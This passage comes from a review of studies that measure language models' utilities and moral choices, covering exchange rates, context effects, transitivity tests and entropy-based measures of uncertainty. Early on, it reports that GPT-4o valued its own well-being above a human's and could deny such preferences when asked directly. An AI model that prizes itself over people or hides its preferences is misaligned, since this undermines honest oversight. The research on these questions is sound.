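N_Y / N_X = e^((b_X − b_Y)/a).

If both slopes are 1 and X's intercept is 2.3 higher, one unit of X is worth about 10 units of Y. If the slopes differ, the rate depends on the quantity. With a_X = 1, a_Y = 0.8 and X's intercept 1 higher, one unit of X is worth 3.5 units of Y, but 100 units of X are worth about 1,100 units of Y, or 11 each. Mazeika and colleagues combine calculations in both directions so that the two rates are reciprocals.

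By this method, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and one atheist's life about as much as the lives of ten Christians. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly. They describe the results as morally concerning but don't compare them with exchange rates from people. The results therefore show that the model departs from equal treatment, but not how far it deviates from human preferences.

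A person's exchange rate can be compared with a model's without a shared anchor, because shifting or rescaling all the utilities doesn't change the rate. Shifting changes both intercepts equally, and rescaling changes the intercepts and slopes by the same factor. The difference between the two rates is best expressed on a logarithmic scale, where valuing one group's lives ten times as much as another's and one tenth as much are equally far from equality.

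A large exchange rate does not necessarily reflect a strong preference. Because the intercept gap is divided by the slope a, a respondent who barely distinguishes one life from ten can have an extreme rate. For example, a slope of 0.3 and an intercept gap of 0.69 give a rate of about 10 to 1. If the square root in the Thurstonian formula equals 1, this respondent would choose one Japanese life over one American life only about 75% of the time. With a slope of 1, the same rate requires a gap of 2.3, and the respondent would choose the Japanese life 99% of the time. Reporting the slope and the choice probability at equal quantities would separate a strong preference about nationality from indifference to numbers.

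### The same choices in five contexts

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities they measured stayed stable when they changed the language, spelling, phrasing and option labels. They also inserted the questions into unrelated software engineering records. The correlations between versions were high for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (June 2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues object that none of these changes gives the model a different task, as happens in everyday use. They placed the choices in a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and compared these versions with a neutral one that had no setting.

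The study tested five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They made more than 1.2 million decisions, about half of which compared countries on traits such as the quality of their culture. The rest compared 50 outcomes from six areas: human life, animals, money, AI power, the model's own survival and world events. Each model compared every pair of outcomes 20 times in each context, 10 times in each order, and could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

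The order of the 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same across contexts. The average Spearman correlation between contexts was 0.96, though this still allows outcomes to move typically by about four places. On average across the models, 61% of outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two contexts. Outcomes such as nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease stayed near the ends of the list, which kept the correlation high, while outcomes closer in value changed places.

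Some of these changes affected how the model ranked human lives. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from replicating and modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing the video blog script, and for none in the other three contexts. Only the Reddit post produced larger differences in rank than the neutral version, so the neutral version was not an average of the others, and an experimenter who uses it is still choosing a context.

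Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and defined the exchange rate between outcomes A and B as the ratio of their utilities, |μ_A/μ_B|. For each pair of outcomes, they divided the largest rate across the five contexts by the smallest. Each model's median for this figure ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an average of 2.47. Using the extremes of five contexts makes the variation look larger than it does between two contexts, where the rate typically changed by a factor of 1.55.

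This ratio compares the utilities of two fixed outcomes, whereas the exchange rate that Mazeika and colleagues calculate compares the quantities at which two goods have equal utility. Trhlik and colleagues asked about only one prevented death or one added year of healthy life per region, which isn't enough to fit a utility curve for lives. They found that the ratio of a life's utility to that of a fixed sum of money varied by a factor of 1.89 across contexts, and inferred that the monetary value of a life can nearly double. But a life with twice the utility of $1 million is not necessarily worth $2 million, because the second million may add less utility than the first.

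Unlike the rate from the fitted curves, the ratio also depends on where the zero is set. Utilities of 4 and 2 give a ratio of 2, but moving the zero up by 1 changes them to 3 and 1, which give a ratio of 3. Ratios are especially unstable when the denominator is near zero. If an outcome's utility falls from 0.2 to 0.1, every exchange rate measured against it doubles, though the preference has barely changed. This probably explains some of the most extreme results, such as the 5% of pairs, on average, that exceeded a factor of 38.

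Reasoning before the choice also increased the variation. In a check on Qwen3-30B, the median factor was 1.36 when the model answered immediately, as in the original study, and 2.33 when it reasoned first. Even without reasoning, the ratio between money and a life varied by a factor of 1.79. Context affects the strength of preferences in both set-ups, but the headline figure of 2.47 overstates how much it affected immediate answers in this model.

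### Why exchange rates are fragile

The exchange rates from fitted curves are fragile for a different reason. Because they are exponentials, they turn a small shift in utility into a large change in quantity. If two goods share the slope a and the gap between their intercepts changes by δ, the rate changes by a factor of

e^(δ/a).

With a slope of 1, a shift of 0.9 multiplies the rate by e^0.9, or about 2.5. This is close to the median factor that Trhlik and colleagues found, although they measured a different ratio. The table shows the effect of the same shift at other slopes.

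| Slope a | Utility added by ten times the quantity | Change in the exchange rate if the intercept gap shifts by 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 6.0 times |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 20 times |

A shift of 0.9 is not especially large. Mazeika and colleagues describe their utilities as lying roughly between −3 and 3, so the shift covers about 15% of that range. If both outcomes have a variance of 1 and the respondent was previously indifferent between them, the shift changes the split from 50/50 to about 74/26. If the two outcomes were already some distance apart, the shift might not change their ranking.

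Ordinary estimation error has the same effect, so an exchange rate reported without an interval looks more precise than it is. Suppose the slope is exactly 1 and the intercept gap has a standard error of 0.2. A 95% interval for the gap extends 0.39 either way, so the interval for a rate of 10 to 1 runs from about 7 to 1 up to 15 to 1. With a slope of 0.5, it runs from about 5 to 1 up to 22 to 1. Uncertainty about the slope would widen both intervals.

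### Do fitted utilities predict behaviour?

Fitted utilities summarise choices between described outcomes, and they may or may not predict what a model does elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Answering an open question goes beyond choosing between "A" and "B", but the model is still only stating a preference.

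*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, June 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. The study first fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, on outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and policies. These utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese to English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won.

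Each task had two versions, one promising an outcome from the top third of the model's own utilities and the other promising one from the bottom third. Three language models then judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcome. If fitted utilities worked as incentives, the texts written for preferred outcomes should have won more often.

| Comparison | How often the first text won | Reliable increases, out of 28 model–task combinations |
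|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Added appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The first result has a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect remains possible. The other two rows show that the models could write better texts and that the judges could recognise them. Larger differences in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

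Models did write worse when the promised outcome was plainly harmful. Texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for a competition with no stated outcome. Zhou and Ackerman chose these causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, and they removed outright refusals before the comparison. Models can therefore respond to a consequence in the prompt, but a high fitted utility was not enough to improve their work.

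Zhou and Ackerman conclude that such utilities are not desires that motivate a model as an animal's preferences would, and that apparently misaligned ones are not necessarily a safety concern. The experiment supports the first claim more directly than the second, because a model that writes equally well whatever its preferences could still give biased advice. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A deviation in utilities may therefore matter when a model recommends one option over another, even if it doesn't affect how well the model writes. No people took part in the writing experiment, so it doesn't show whether human effort would have followed human utilities more closely.

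## Do a model's moral choices form a consistent ranking at all?

A Bradley–Terry or Thurstonian fit assigns a number to every value or outcome, so it always produces a ranking, even if the model's choices don't form a consistent one. Wasson and colleagues give the example of a model that helps choose among three targets with the same military value but different side effects. Striking target A makes civilians watch soldiers die, striking B destroys an ally's tank, and striking C destroys a religious site. The model might judge A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A.

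If u is the wrongness of each strike, these judgements require

u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

so A would have to be worse than itself. No numbers satisfy this, and no ranking can represent the choices. The model also has no least wrong target, because for each one there is another that it judges less wrong. A reader of any single answer wouldn't notice the problem, since the model could justify each of the three judgements sensibly.

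### Three tests for a ranking

Models answer with probabilities, so researchers have to decide how high a probability must be before it counts as a judgement. Let P_xy be the probability that the model judges x morally worse than y. Wasson and colleagues first test whether there is a single order where P_xy is at least 0.5 whenever x is placed above y. Their second test raises the threshold to 0.9.

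The third test allows a mixture of orders. The model might draw an order at random for each answer, as if it were sometimes more concerned about disloyalty and sometimes about cruelty. P_xy is then the total probability of the orders that place x above y. Any order with x above y and y above z also has x above z, so

P_xz ≥ P_xy + P_yz − 1.

If 90% of the draws place x above y and 90% place y above z, at least 80% must do both, so P_xz must be at least 0.8. With five options or fewer, probabilities that satisfy this condition for every three options can always be produced by some mixture of orders. With seven options, this condition is not enough, so the researchers had a computer search for a mixture of the 5,040 possible orders that reproduces all the probabilities.

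These invented results for three acts show how the tests differ.

| P_xy | P_yz | P_xz | One order, half the time | One order, nine times in ten | Mixture of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | Pass | Pass | Fail |

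In the third row, the model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x more often than not, which is a cycle. Its choices could still come from a mixture of consistent orders, for instance xyz 40% of the time and yzx, zxy and zyx 20% of the time each. The respondent in the last row follows a single order at least 91% of the time but still fails the mixture test, because its near-certainty about the first two pairs would require near-certainty about the third, which it lacks.

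### Results for five models

The experiment covers seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. One-sentence vignettes, some of which Kirgis also used, each describe a violation of one principle. Wasson and colleagues arranged them in six blocks of decreasing severity, each with one vignette per principle. In the fourth block, for example, a woman swerves her car to run over a squirrel (physical care), and a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team (loyalty). The seven vignettes in a block form 21 pairs, and each pair appeared in both orders. Six blocks in two orders give 12 sets of choice probabilities per model, and 60 across all models.

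| Model | One order, half the time | One order, nine times in ten | Mixture of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' moral choices have only partial and unstable structure. Still, the 60% pass rate on the easiest test is far above chance. The 21 pairs allow 2,097,152 patterns of leanings, and only 5,040 of them form a ranking, so a model that settled each pair by coin flip would pass about once in 400 attempts.

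A set fails if even one of the 35 possible triples of principles forms a cycle, and 15 of the 24 failed sets had only one cycle. Wasson and colleagues list 39 cycles among 2,100 triples, or about 2%, compared with 25% for coin flips and less than 1% for the largest models in *Utility Engineering*. For most of the failed sets, a fitted ranking would therefore misrepresent only a few comparisons between principles.

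Few sets met the nine-in-ten threshold because most models had some weak leanings. DeepSeek passed the first test nine times and never met the threshold, so it often had a ranking but never followed it firmly throughout. The low pass rate on the mixture test is partly due to how strict that test is. At least three of the eight sets that met the nine-in-ten threshold failed the mixture test, as does the last row of the invented examples. These sets are close to a single firm order, so their failure doesn't indicate confused choices.

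### When presentation order decides the ranking

It may be reasonable for a model to rank the principles differently in different blocks, because the vignettes differ. Swapping the order of the two vignettes in a pair should change nothing, but it changed the result in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. Three of the four stable combinations were from GPT-5.2 and the other was from DeepSeek. In eight of the 30, the choices formed a ranking in one order but not the other. In Grok's fourth block, the swap moved physical care from the worst violation to the second least serious.

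If a model's leaning on a pair reverses when the vignettes swap places, the model has favoured the same position both times. Gemini favoured the same position on 20 of the 21 pairs in the fifth block, yet its answers in both presentations passed the first test. Position alone can produce a perfect ranking. If an experimenter orders the principles in a list and always shows the higher one in each pair first, a model that always picks the first vignette will rank the principles in the order of the list. It will reverse that ranking when the vignettes swap places. Wasson and colleagues therefore treat a ranking as necessary for weighing moral values but not as proof that a model does so.

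People seem to do better than models on transitivity, though the test is stricter for models. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that there is no unambiguous evidence of individuals with intransitive preferences. Wasson and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Regenwetter and others that found human moral judgements transitive under suitable statistical models. Estimates from a person's repeated choices contain sampling error, so researchers allow small violations. Token probabilities contain no such error, so even a small violation can make a model fail.

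Later training may cause some of the cycles. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, two older families of open models. The models' choices were generally transitive, and only versions that Meta had tuned for chat or for following instructions violated transitivity.

### How averaging creates a ranking

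Researchers often average a model's answers over many dilemmas before ranking anything. Wasson and colleagues also averaged the 12 probabilities for each pair of principles, then repeated their tests. Every model except Llama 4 now passed both the first test and the mixture test, though none reached the nine-in-ten threshold. All four placed physical care first and loyalty last, as most people did in the 2025 study. Gemini passed the mixture test on its averages, although none of its 12 separate sets had passed it.

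An invented example shows how averaging can do this. Each number is the probability that a model judges the first act worse than the second.

| Set of choices | A over B | B over C | A over C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | None: A over B over C over A |
| Second set | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 | None: A over C over B over A |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | A, B, C |

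Both sets contain a cycle and fail the mixture test. Their average passes both tests, but the model didn't follow the resulting ranking in either set.

Passing the mixture test after averaging is especially weak evidence. Averaging can turn failures into a pass, but never the reverse, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. Averaging also tends to pull probabilities towards one half, where violations are harder to produce. For example, three acts cannot violate the mixture condition if all the pairwise choice probabilities are between one third and two thirds.

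Wasson and colleagues state that the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of the rankings from those models' separate sets. Their detailed results show that this is true of DeepSeek and Grok, and also of Gemini, but not of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 produced its averaged ranking in both presentations of the fourth block, so the average describes some of its choices.

The researchers call the averaged ranking an artefact, but this may be too strong. Averaging over both presentation orders also cancels a preference for one position, and can reveal a weak tendency that this preference had hidden. A comparison with human ratings of the vignettes suggests that such a tendency exists. Averaged over the six blocks, the human ratings put the principles in the order physical care, sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty. GPT-5.2 and Gemini share one averaged ranking,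 which matches the human order on 18 of the 21 pairs.

These models may therefore tend to judge the individual wrongs roughly as people do. They could still rank the principles differently, because the vignettes are not equally severe. Raters considered the physical care violation worse than the loyalty violation in every block. The averaged ranking also doesn't reliably predict the answer a user receives to a particular question in a particular presentation order.

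### Several orderings in one model

Averaging can also turn consistent rankings into a cycle. Suppose a model ranks x first, then y, then z in a third of its answers, uses the order yzx in another third, and zxy in the rest. Two thirds of its answers then place x above y, two thirds place y above z, and two thirds place z above x. Condorcet described this paradox for groups of voters in 1785. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) proposes that something similar happens within a language model, because it learns from texts by millions of authors with incompatible values and from annotators who may apply different standards.

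The study tested seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on characters from the Moral Machine. Each of the 50 items was one pedestrian, such as a male executive or an old woman, and some items included a signal showing whether the person was crossing legally. The models had to say which of two pedestrians should be sacrificed. Every pair appeared in both orders under four wordings of the instructions, and each model answered every version repeatedly. For comparison, the models also chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life.

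Chawla and colleagues fit a mixture Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that several sets of scores lie behind the answers. For each answer, the respondent draws component k with probability π_k. It then either flips a coin, with probability α_k, or chooses by that component's scores:

P(i over j) = Σ π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^(−(θ_ik − θ_jk)))].

The sum runs over up to five components, and θ_ik is the score of item i in component k. With one component and no coin flips, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The formula includes coin flips because AI models' answers sometimes contain a statement that the choice is random.

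The researchers summarise the weights π_k with the exponential of their entropy, which gives an effective number of components. Two equally common components give a value of 2, and adding a rare third component raises it only slightly. The table shows this number for the Moral Machine choices.

| Respondent | Effective number of components |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 |
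| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 |
| People | 2.57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 |

The largest human component, with a weight of 59%, favors children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The second, with a weight of 26%, favors doctors, executives and people who obey the law over children and pregnant women. Gemma 4's single component resembles the largest human one, with a Spearman correlation of 0.68. It doesn't match the second, and its correlation with the third, which has a weight of 15%, is about zero. The human answers come from many visitors, so their components may be groups of people who disagree. Several components in a model would mean that a single respondent has conflicting preferences.

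Comparing components can give a different result from comparing overall rankings. Qwen 3.6 and GPT-OSS have similar overall rankings, although some of their components disagree. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS differ overall but share some similar components. A single rank correlation between a model and people could likewise be low even if the model agrees with one part of the population, or high even if none of the model's components agrees with people.

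Chawla and colleagues then tested whether the extra components improve prediction. They divided the pairs of items into five parts, fitted the scores on four, and predicted the choices in the fifth. The mixture matched or outperformed a single set of scores in most cases, with the largest gains for the Moral Machine and the half-lives. The tested pairs were not used in the fitting, so the gains don't come merely from having more parameters.

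### What the components might be

Better predictions don't show that the components are separate moral outlooks. Several models also had more than one component when they compared city populations, where the right answer doesn't depend on values. Denver ranked third of 50 cities in two of DeepSeek-R1's components and 41st in the dominant one. Chawla and colleagues attribute the multiple components in factual tasks to confusion about particular items, and those in moral tasks to plural values. The method doesn't distinguish these explanations, and moral dilemmas have no answer key that could reveal confusion.

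The fit uses only the total number of times each item won against each other item. These totals don't record which answers came from the same component, so the fitted components depend heavily on the assumed form of the statistical model. For example, in an even mixture of the order xyz and its reverse, each item has a one-half probability of beating any other, as it would if coin flips decided the answers.

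Chawla and colleagues tested whether their method could recover known components from artificial data. Recovery was good for up to four components but worse for five, mainly for the rare ones. It failed when coin flips dominated the answers, or when the components were both numerous and similar to one another. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 is close to the maximum of five, where recovery is least reliable. Qwen 2.5's 2.81 is also doubtful, because its fit on the Moral Machine converged poorly, as did three fits on other tasks.

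### Does a single noisy ranking rule out such choices?

Chawla and colleagues' case against a single ranking starts from strong stochastic transitivity. This condition states that if a respondent chooses x over y and y over z at least half the time, then

P_xz ≥ max(P_xy, P_yz).

The larger step from x to z should produce a choice at least as firm as either smaller step. Wasson and colleagues first use a weaker test, which requires only that P_xz be at least one half.

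For each model, Chawla and colleagues measured the average amount by which the probabilities fell short of the stronger condition. They compared this with the shortfall in simulated data, where a single ranking determined every probability and only chance caused violations. The real shortfalls were larger in nearly all cases, and remained larger when the wording and presentation order were held fixed. With both fixed, the typical excess on the Moral Machine ranged from 3 to 9 percentage points. The simulation uses differences in average win rate to approximate differences in utility, which works well only if the items' utilities are fairly close.

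They conclude that no single set of utilities can explain the choices, because every random utility model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. This is true under their definition, in which the noise has the same distribution for every item. It isn't true of the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fit, in which each outcome has its own variance. Suppose three outcomes have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 10, 0.01 and 0.01. Then

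P(first over second) = Φ(1/√10.01) ≈ 0.62,

P(second over third) = Φ(1/√0.02) ≈ 1.00,

P(first over third) = Φ(2/√10.01) ≈ 0.74.

Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last probability to be at least as high as the second, but it is 26 percentage points lower. The respondent's mean utilities still have a single fixed order, but the first outcome's utility fluctuates so much that it sometimes falls below both others. Violating strong stochastic transitivity therefore does not by itself rule out a single noisy ranking.

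A cycle is better evidence against a consistent ranking. In the Thurstonian model, the outcome with the higher mean is chosen at least half the time, whatever the variances, so only chance error in the counts could produce a cycle. GPT-OSS chose to sacrifice the male athlete rather than the male executive, the executive rather than the old woman, and, by a wide margin, the old woman rather than the athlete. Unequal variances cannot explain this cycle, but they could explain part of the mixture's advantage in prediction, because Chawla and colleagues compared the mixture only with models in which all items have the same noise.

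Neither explanation fits Gemma 4. It violated strong stochastic transitivity on the Moral Machine more than the simulation predicted, even within fixed conditions, but the mixture model assigned it a single component. Something other than a mixture of orderings must explain its violations, possibly unequal noise.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Wasson and colleagues found that mixtures of rankings rarely fit a model's choices, while Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures often predict them better than a single ranking. Much of the contrast comes from pooling. Wasson and colleagues tested each block and presentation order separately, whereas Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to answers pooled over eight conditions (four wordings in two presentation orders). If a model followed one ranking within each condition, its pooled answers would be a mixture of up to eight rankings.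 When Wasson and colleagues pooled their own data, four of five models passed the mixture test.

Chawla and colleagues checked that violations of strong stochastic transitivity persist within each condition, so pooling isn't the only cause. But the check doesn't cover the components, which come from the pooled answers.

The studies also use different standards for a good fit. In Wasson and colleagues' test, a mixture has to reproduce all 21 probabilities almost exactly, and one slightly unusual pair can make it fail. Chawla and colleagues test only whether a mixture predicts better than a single set of Bradley–Terry scores, so a mixture can pass while fitting imperfectly. Their single-order model is also harder to satisfy than Wasson and colleagues' first test. A respondent with probabilities of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.50 passes that test, but no set of Bradley–Terry scores comes close to those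 probabilities.

Differences in the data may also contribute. Wasson and colleagues compared seven vignettes at a time and read the first-token probabilities of larger, mostly commercial models with reasoning switched off. Chawla and colleagues compared 50 pedestrians using sampled answers from smaller open models, some of which reasoned first. Researchers could test whether a model really holds several orderings by fitting the mixture separately within each wording and presentation order and checking whether the same components recur.

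### A test from consumer economics

Economists have long tested whether a shopper's purchases could come from one stable set of preferences. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) applied this method to 39 models available in October 2024. The models rated five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including ones about whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, or to use personal data without consent to benefit society.

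After one unrestricted round, each model answered 160 rounds in which its ratings of five statements had to add up to a set weighted total. In each of these rounds, the model picked from a list of 100 combinations of ratings that met the total. In one round, each point of agreement with the first statement counts as 2, each point for the others counts as 1, and the total has to be 12. Ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 5, 1, 0, 1, 0 both meet it. In the other rounds, a different statement has the larger weight, or some ratings are counted down from 5 instead of up from 0.

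A model that chooses a combination is treated as preferring it to every other combination within the same budget. Roughly, the generalised axiom of revealed preference forbids a chain of such preferences that leads back to its start, which extends the idea of a cycle to overlapping budgets. Choices satisfy the axiom exactly when some utility function could explain them. Seror scores each model's consistency from 0 to 1, where 1 means no contradictions, and compares the score with those of 1,000 simulated respondents who pick at random from the same lists.

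Two models, Claude 3 Sonnet and an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored as high as the top 1% of random respondents. Five more scored as high as the top 5%. If all 39 models had chosen at random, about two would have reached the top 5%, so seven is more than chance would normally produce. One or two of the seven may still have passed by luck, and the test cannot distinguish the other 32 models from random choice at this level. Some of those 32 picked "Option 1" round after round.

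The scores are low even among the models that passed, and the lowest of the seven is 0.333. This is partly because each model sees only 100 of the 521 combinations that a budget of this kind allows. Its preferred combination is usually missing, so even a perfectly consistent respondent may appear to contradict itself. Seror therefore treats the scores as lower bounds.

Seror also estimated each model's ideal ratings and found that most were near the middle of the scale. This may be weak evidence of moral moderation, because the rounds are symmetrical and random picks would also average 2.5. Llama 3.2 1B rated every statement 0 when it could choose freely, but its estimated ideals were between 2.2 and 2.8.

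To compare the seven models, Seror built a similarity network from 500 artificial datasets, each combining 20 answers from every model. For each dataset, Seror sorted the models into groups whose pooled answers met a consistency threshold of 0.333. The similarity of two models is the share of datasets in which they were in the same group. It ranged from 24% to 48% and averaged about 30%. At a similarity threshold of 25%, the six models other than Llama 3.2 1B were all linked to one another.

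Seror interprets the links as a shared core of moral reasoning, but each link connects only two models. Every pair could share a group in a quarter of the datasets without all six models ever sharing one. An average of 30% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two random respondents would share a group. As Seror points out, a single utility function could explain quite different choices by two models, so a high similarity means that their choices are compatible, not necessarily alike.

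## How is a model's uncertainty about a moral choice measured?

An average choice probability of one half can mean that a model has no clear preference, or that it firmly picks opposite actions under different wordings. Scherrer and colleagues designed their 2023 survey, MoralChoice, to tell these cases apart. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* later applied the survey's central measure to newer models, which were more decisive.

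### Indecision within and between wordings

MoralChoice contains 687 clear scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Each scenario has two possible actions and six question forms, made from three templates that each present the actions in both orders. The model has to pick a letter in one template, repeat its preferred action in another and compare the two actions in the third.

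The action likelihood is the model's choice probability for one action, which Scherrer and colleagues estimated from ten replies per form for ambiguous scenarios and five for clear ones. If p_z is the likelihood of the first action under form z, the average over the six forms is

p̄ = (1/6) Σ p_z.

The entropy of a choice between two actions is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which has a maximum of 1. The entropy of the average, H(p̄), includes both kinds of indecision. Averaging the six values of H(p_z) instead gives the indecision within a typical form. Consistency is 1 minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each form's answers from p̄. That divergence equals H(p̄) minus the average of H(p_z), so

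H(p̄) = average of H(p_z) + (1 − consistency).

The invented models below show how the two parts combine.

| Likelihood of the first action in the six forms | Entropy of the average | Average entropy within forms | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in all six | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in three forms, 0 in three | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 in three forms, 0.15 in three | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 in all six | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1 |

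Scherrer and colleagues call a model certain if its average entropy within forms is below 0.7, and consistent if its consistency is above 0.6. These thresholds are lenient. A model that behaved on every scenario like the one with likelihoods of 0.85 and 0.15 would count as both, even though its usual choice reverses between forms.

Most of the 28 models chose the sensible action in the clear scenarios, but the smallest often showed no clear preference even there. Three small OpenAI models strongly favored one answer within each form of the question, but their answers conflicted between forms, partly because they responded to the order of the options. Small models from Google and the BigScience project were fairly consistent across forms but showed no strong preference within each one.

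A few larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, had clear preferences in many of the ambiguous scenarios, unlike most of the models. Their entropy averaged about 0.7, which Scherrer and colleagues describe as roughly an 80 to 20 split. But the same average could come from even splits on 70% of the scenarios and complete certainty on the rest. GPT-4, PaLM 2 and two Claude models tended to prefer the same actions. For example, all four leaned strongly towards refusing to help the mother die.

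If a model gave no valid answer under a form, Scherrer and colleagues set its likelihood to 0.5, so a model that refuses to answer looks undecided. They reduced this problem by instructing models not to refuse. Small samples can make a model look more decided within a form than it is, because a few random replies often split unevenly. With five replies per form, a model that chose at random would have an average entropy within forms of about 0.83 and a consistency of about 0.86, though both should be 1. With ten replies, the figures would be 0.92 and 0.94.

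A model may also change its answer for a good reason. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tests dilemmas that escalate over several levels, and scores decisiveness as

D = 1 − 4 × average of p(1 − p),

where p is the probability of an action at each level. A model that always acts at low levels and never acts at high ones has a D of 1. If the researchers had averaged the probabilities across levels before applying the formula, the result could have been 0.

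### Splitting entropy across scenarios

Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, split entropy in a similar way, but across scenarios instead of question forms. They tested 32 open models on Moral Machine dilemmas, with 1,000 scenarios for each of the nine moral features, and read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". If p is the probability of one answer in a given scenario, they define

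total entropy = H(average of p),

conditional entropy = average of H(p),

mutual information = total entropy − conditional entropy.

Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the model's answer remains after the model is given a particular scenario. Mutual information measures how much the answer depends on the scenario.

| Probability of "1" | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
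|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every scenario | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 in half the scenarios, 0.01 in the rest | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 in every scenario | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

High total entropy therefore doesn't show that a model is undecided. The model in the middle row is almost certain about every scenario, but its total entropy is high only because it gives each answer equally often across the scenarios.

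High mutual information doesn't show which preference the model has. If the younger group appears equally often under each number, a model that always spares the young and one that always spares the old both have a mutual information of 1. The bottom row could describe a model that picks the first case in every scenario. If such a model sometimes picked the second case instead, its total entropy would rise, but it might not have become less certain about the moral question.

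Kwon and colleagues also mention a different kind of mutual information, which they don't calculate. In Bayesian statistics, training data leave some doubt about a model's parameters, because many settings could fit the data. For a single scenario x, the effect of this doubt on the answer y is

I(y; θ | x) = H(average of p over θ) − average of H(p) over θ,

where θ stands for the possible parameter settings. If half the plausible settings give a probability of 0.99 and half give 0.01, this quantity is 0.92, and better training data might settle the question. If every setting gives 0.5, the quantity is zero and the model is undecided whatever the parameters.

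The formula has the same form as the one for question forms and the one for scenarios. Only the thing that varies is different.

| What varies | What the difference in entropy measures |
|---|---|
| Question form, same scenario | Inconsistency between wordings |
| Scenario, same model | Dependence on the scenario |
| Parameters, same scenario | Doubt about the model's parameters |

A model should usually answer different dilemmas differently, but its answer shouldn't change when the same dilemma is reworded. The term "mutual information" can refer to a measure of either kind of variation, so a reader needs to know what the researchers averaged over.

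Kwon and colleagues found that confidence varied more between models than between moral features. Most Gemma models were very confident, while most Llama models were much less confident. People as a group strongly favour saving more lives but are almost evenly split on whether the car should swerve. Most models, however, were about equally confident in both kinds of dilemma.

### The dropout experiment

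Kwon and colleagues then tested whether making models less certain would bring them closer to people. They used dropout, which sets randomly chosen values inside a network to zero. Engineers normally use it only during training, to stop a network from relying too much on a few connections. The researchers instead used it while the models were answering, zeroing 5% or 10% of the attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others.

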